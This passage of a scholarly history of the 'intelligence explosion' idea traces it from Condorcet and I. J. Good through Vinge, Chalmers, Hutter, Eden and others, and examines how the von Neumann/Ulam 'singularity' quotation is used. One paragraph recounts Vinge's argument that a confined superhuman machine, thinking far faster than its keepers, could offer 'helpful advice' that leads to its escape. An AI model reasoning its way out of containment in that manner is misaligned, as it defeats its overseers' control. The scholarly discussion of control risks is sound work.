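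Mahendra Prasad has argued in *AI Magazine* that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who died in 1794, produced the first hypothesis and the first mathematical model of an intelligence explosion. Condorcet expected growing knowledge to improve education and human abilities, which would then produce more knowledge. This feedback loop resembles Good's but involves people instead of machines, so whether Condorcet came first depends on how important one considers the machines.

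In John W. Campbell's short story "The Last Evolution" (1932), intelligent machines create successors that surpass both them and humanity. Campbell also has a firmer link to Vinge than von Neumann does, because he edited *Analog* when it published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" in 1966. This does not show that Vinge had read the 1932 story or drew on it.

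## The passage beside I. J. Good's paper in writing on AI

Campbell wrote fiction about machines that build their own successors, and the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on Turing's codebreaking team in the Second World War, turned the same idea into an argument. In 1993, Vinge quoted that argument right after the Ulam passage. Nothing in Good's paper supports the idea that he was continuing something von Neumann began, though many writers on AI have since put the two passages side by side as if he were.

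### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, wrote mostly about how the brain might store and recall meanings, and how engineers might copy this with a very large artificial neural network. The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph near the beginning:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
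2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than everyone at every intellectual activity, so it must be better than its designers at designing machines. The definition doesn't show that anyone can build one. Good's argument that people could was based partly on a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that if people could build a machine of ordinary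 intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Machines could go on designing better machines forever without getting much better overall. Toby Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives the example of a system in which each generation improves by half as much as the one before. If its intelligence starts at 1, it rises to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, but never reaches 2. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this, and Good gave no reason to expect them.

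Good also didn't explain how to make the machine docile, and his wording is odd because it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he had written that the explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1965 he sounded more hopeful. He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much as the economist J. M. Keynes, whose value to the world someone had put at 100 billion pounds or more. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might also make the human race redundant.

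Good never used the word "singularity" in the paper, and none of its more than one hundred references is to Ulam or von Neumann. For the intelligence explosion, the only sources he cited were three of his own texts, from 1951, 1959 and 1962. The first is a book review published seven years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. If Good already had the idea in that review, as his citation implies, he can't have taken it from the obituary. He might have heard of von Neumann's views some other way, but there is no sign of it.

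The two texts also make different claims. Ulam described a process already under way across all of technology, and didn't say what would cause the break in human affairs. Good described a mechanism that starts with a single machine, and he saw that people would have to control it. Either claim could be true without the other. Technology could speed up until life became unrecognizable without any machine surpassing people, and an intelligence explosion could begin while everything else was progressing slowly. Good came closest to Ulam in his conclusions, where he wrote that the explosion would change society "in an unimaginable way". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

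### The pairing after Vinge

Vinge put Ulam's passage beside Good's paper partly to contrast normal progress with superhuman intelligence, and he cited Good as evidence that people in the 1960s recognized some implications of superhuman intelligence. He thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". In Vinge's view, a machine like the one Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

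Later writers often paired the passage with Good's paper but left out the contrast between them. Three of the texts in the table below are about the Singularity in general: philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), AI researcher Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), and Walsh's paper. Amnon Eden, of a London think tank called the Sapience Project, wrote *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) for policymakers. The other texts have narrower subjects. In *Scientists in silico?*, McBride (2017) asked whether AI will take over scientific research. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) tried to calculate how likely human-level AI is in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, and Eliot (2020) applied the idea to law in *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity*. The sample was hand-picked to show different uses of the passage, so it can't be used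 to estimate how common each use is.

| Text | Whom it credits | Names Ulam? | Does Good follow? | What the passage is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Von Neumann, as paraphrased by Ulam | Yes | Yes | An early, partial sighting of the idea |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Good for the argument, Vinge for the word | In a footnote | No, Good comes first | A note on the word |
| Hutter, 2012 | Ulam, Good and others | Yes, without von Neumann | Yes | One item in a list of early thinkers |
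| Eden, 2016 | Von Neumann | Only in a citation | Yes, after Turing | Part of the definition |
| Walsh, 2016 | Several thinkers, starting with this conversation | Yes | Yes | The start of a short history |
| McBride, 2017 | Ulam | Yes | Yes | A historical aside |
| Lara and colleagues, 2019 | Von Neumann | Only in a citation | No | First technological use of the word |
| Eliot, 2020 | Von Neumann | As "Ulman" | Yes | The start of the idea |

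Some of these writers plainly took the passage from Vinge. Chalmers says so in his footnote. Walsh cites the obituary under Vinge's mistaken title, "Tribute to John von Neumann", and adds "with John von Neumann" to the quotation in brackets to show whose conversation it was. McBride gives the correct title but omits "One conversation centered on", as Kurzweil had. Unlike Kurzweil, McBride credits the rest of the sentence to Ulam, which may be closer to the truth.

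Eden made a more damaging cut by starting his quotation at "essential singularity", which left out Ulam's "gives the appearance of approaching some". He wrote instead that von Neumann "forecasted the arrival" of this singularity, turning an impression from a conversation into a prediction. Later in the report he called the sentence von Neumann's "canonical definition". Eden defines the Singularity as acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together, and he uses the passage to illustrate discontinuity. He also argues that the word seems to come from the physics of black holes, not from mathematics. This fits Vinge's 1983 column, but it is hard to reconcile with crediting the word to a 1958 obituary that has another term from complex analysis on the next page.

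Later writers also cut Good's paragraph short. Vinge quoted it with the condition about docility, but Chalmers, Walsh, McBride and Eliot stopped at "the last invention that man need ever make", and only McBride marked the omission with an ellipsis. Without the condition, Good sounds as if he saw no problem of control. Eliot wrote that Good urged people to build the machine "rather than emphasizing the dangers", which fairly describes the paper's opening sentence but not the full paragraph. McBride followed his quotation with Bowden's joke about making brains by the usual method, and called the joke perhaps the best argument against ever building an ultraintelligent machine. He didn't mention that Good had discussed it in the same paper, as an example of how clever people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

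Other writers on AI start from Good and do not rely on the passage. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long analysis of how quickly self-improving AI might grow, opens with Good's paragraph. In *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the dangers of advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Good might have been the first to state the essentials of the scenario. Bostrom had quoted Ulam's sentence in a 2005 history of transhumanism, but there too he credited Good with tying the singularity to AI. History of Information's reference page *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits Good with the whole concept. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), by the statistician David Donoho, traces current talk of an "AI Singularity" to more recent writers, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

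### Whether any argument depends on the passage

Chalmers broke the case for an intelligence explosion into three premises, so we can check where the passage might matter. The first is that human-level AI will arrive before long, the second that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards, and the third that this will soon lead to AI far beyond human level. Each premise assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Good's reasoning supports the third premise. For the first, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that a working emulation would count as AI.

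The Ulam passage isn't evidence for any of this. Accelerating technology might bring human-level AI sooner, but that adds little support for the first premise. Chalmers thought that software was the main bottleneck and that extrapolating hardware trends was a poor guide, and he set his time limit in centuries to be safe. At most, the passage is testimony that von Neumann or Ulam once had a thought of this kind. Ulam didn't report any reasons for it, so even a reader who greatly admires both men has little reason to accept it.

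Arguments about danger don't depend on the passage either. Vinge took up the problem of control that Good had touched on. He considered a proposal by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, to confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters. Over a few such years, he argued, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This argument depends on how fast the machine thinks compared with its keepers, and would work just as well if technology in general had stopped accelerating. Even Eden, who gives von Neumann so much credit, doesn't use the passage to support his argument that the risk comes from machines that are indifferent to people.

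Most of these writers take only the word "singularity" from the passage, and Walsh objects to it. He points out that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never produces a mathematical singularity. He adds that even exponential growth depends on how one measures intelligence, because on a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. The first objection doesn't apply to Good, who neither used the word nor specified a rate of growth.

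Some later versions of the idea would involve a true mathematical singularity. In one that Chalmers describes, each generation of machines spends two years of its own time building a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. To outside observers, the first step takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, for a total of four years. After ten steps, with about a day and a half left, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as the first ones and about 2.6 times as intelligent. At four years, their speed and intelligence would both be infinite. Chalmers doubts that physics allows this to continue without limit, and Hutter thinks it will probably prevent a strict singularity. Hutter therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly far beyond the human level, from an "intelligence singularity", in which it becomes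 infinite in a finite time.

### Borrowed authority

The passage can still help persuade people, even if no argument depends on it. Von Neumann was one of the founders of computing, so a reader who sees his name at the start of a history of superintelligent AI may assume that he predicted it. Eliot encourages this mistake. After the quotation, he writes that "the sentiment at the time" was that computers might match or surpass human intelligence, although Ulam's sentence doesn't mention computers. He then contrasts the unsupported visions of science fiction writers with the forecasts of "bona fide scientists" who know the technology, and says that Good "extended the singularity notion". Good himself was less dismissive of science fiction, and found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside it.

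Eden had more reason to want a famous name, because he wanted to convince policymakers that the debate over AI risk had serious origins. He was writing against critics who, he said, denied that the debate was legitimate at all. Eden wrote that von Neumann's notion coincided "in time and nature" with Turing's expectation of intelligent machines. The dates are close, but Turing was writing about thinking machines, which do not appear in Ulam's passage.

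Chalmers separates a loose sense of "singularity", in which faster and faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, from what he calls the core sense, Good's intelligence explosion. Defenders of the citation can reply that the Ulam passage fits the loose sense well, even if it doesn't anticipate superintelligence. It only hints at unpredictability, however. People who quote the passage also may not want to promote the idea. Walsh put it at the start of a paper arguing that runaway growth in machine intelligence is improbable. The charge of borrowed authority seems right about Eliot and largely right about Eden, who both present von Neumann's view as more definite or closer to AI than Ulam's sentence supports. It would be unfair to Vinge, who pointed out the difference, or to Chalmers and Hutter, who mention the passage only in passing.

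Lara and his colleagues call von Neumann the first to explicitly use the word "singularity" in a technological context, which is more than Ulam reported. They don't use this claim in their calculation, which applies Bayes' theorem to milestones such as a computer's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov and gives human-level AI a probability of 83%. They do rely on von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata, which they cite to show that a machine can copy itself. That theory is a better source for connecting him with Good's mechanism, because in it he argued that machines above a certain level of complexity could build others as complex as themselves, or more so. But he did not claim that such machines would become more intelligent than people.
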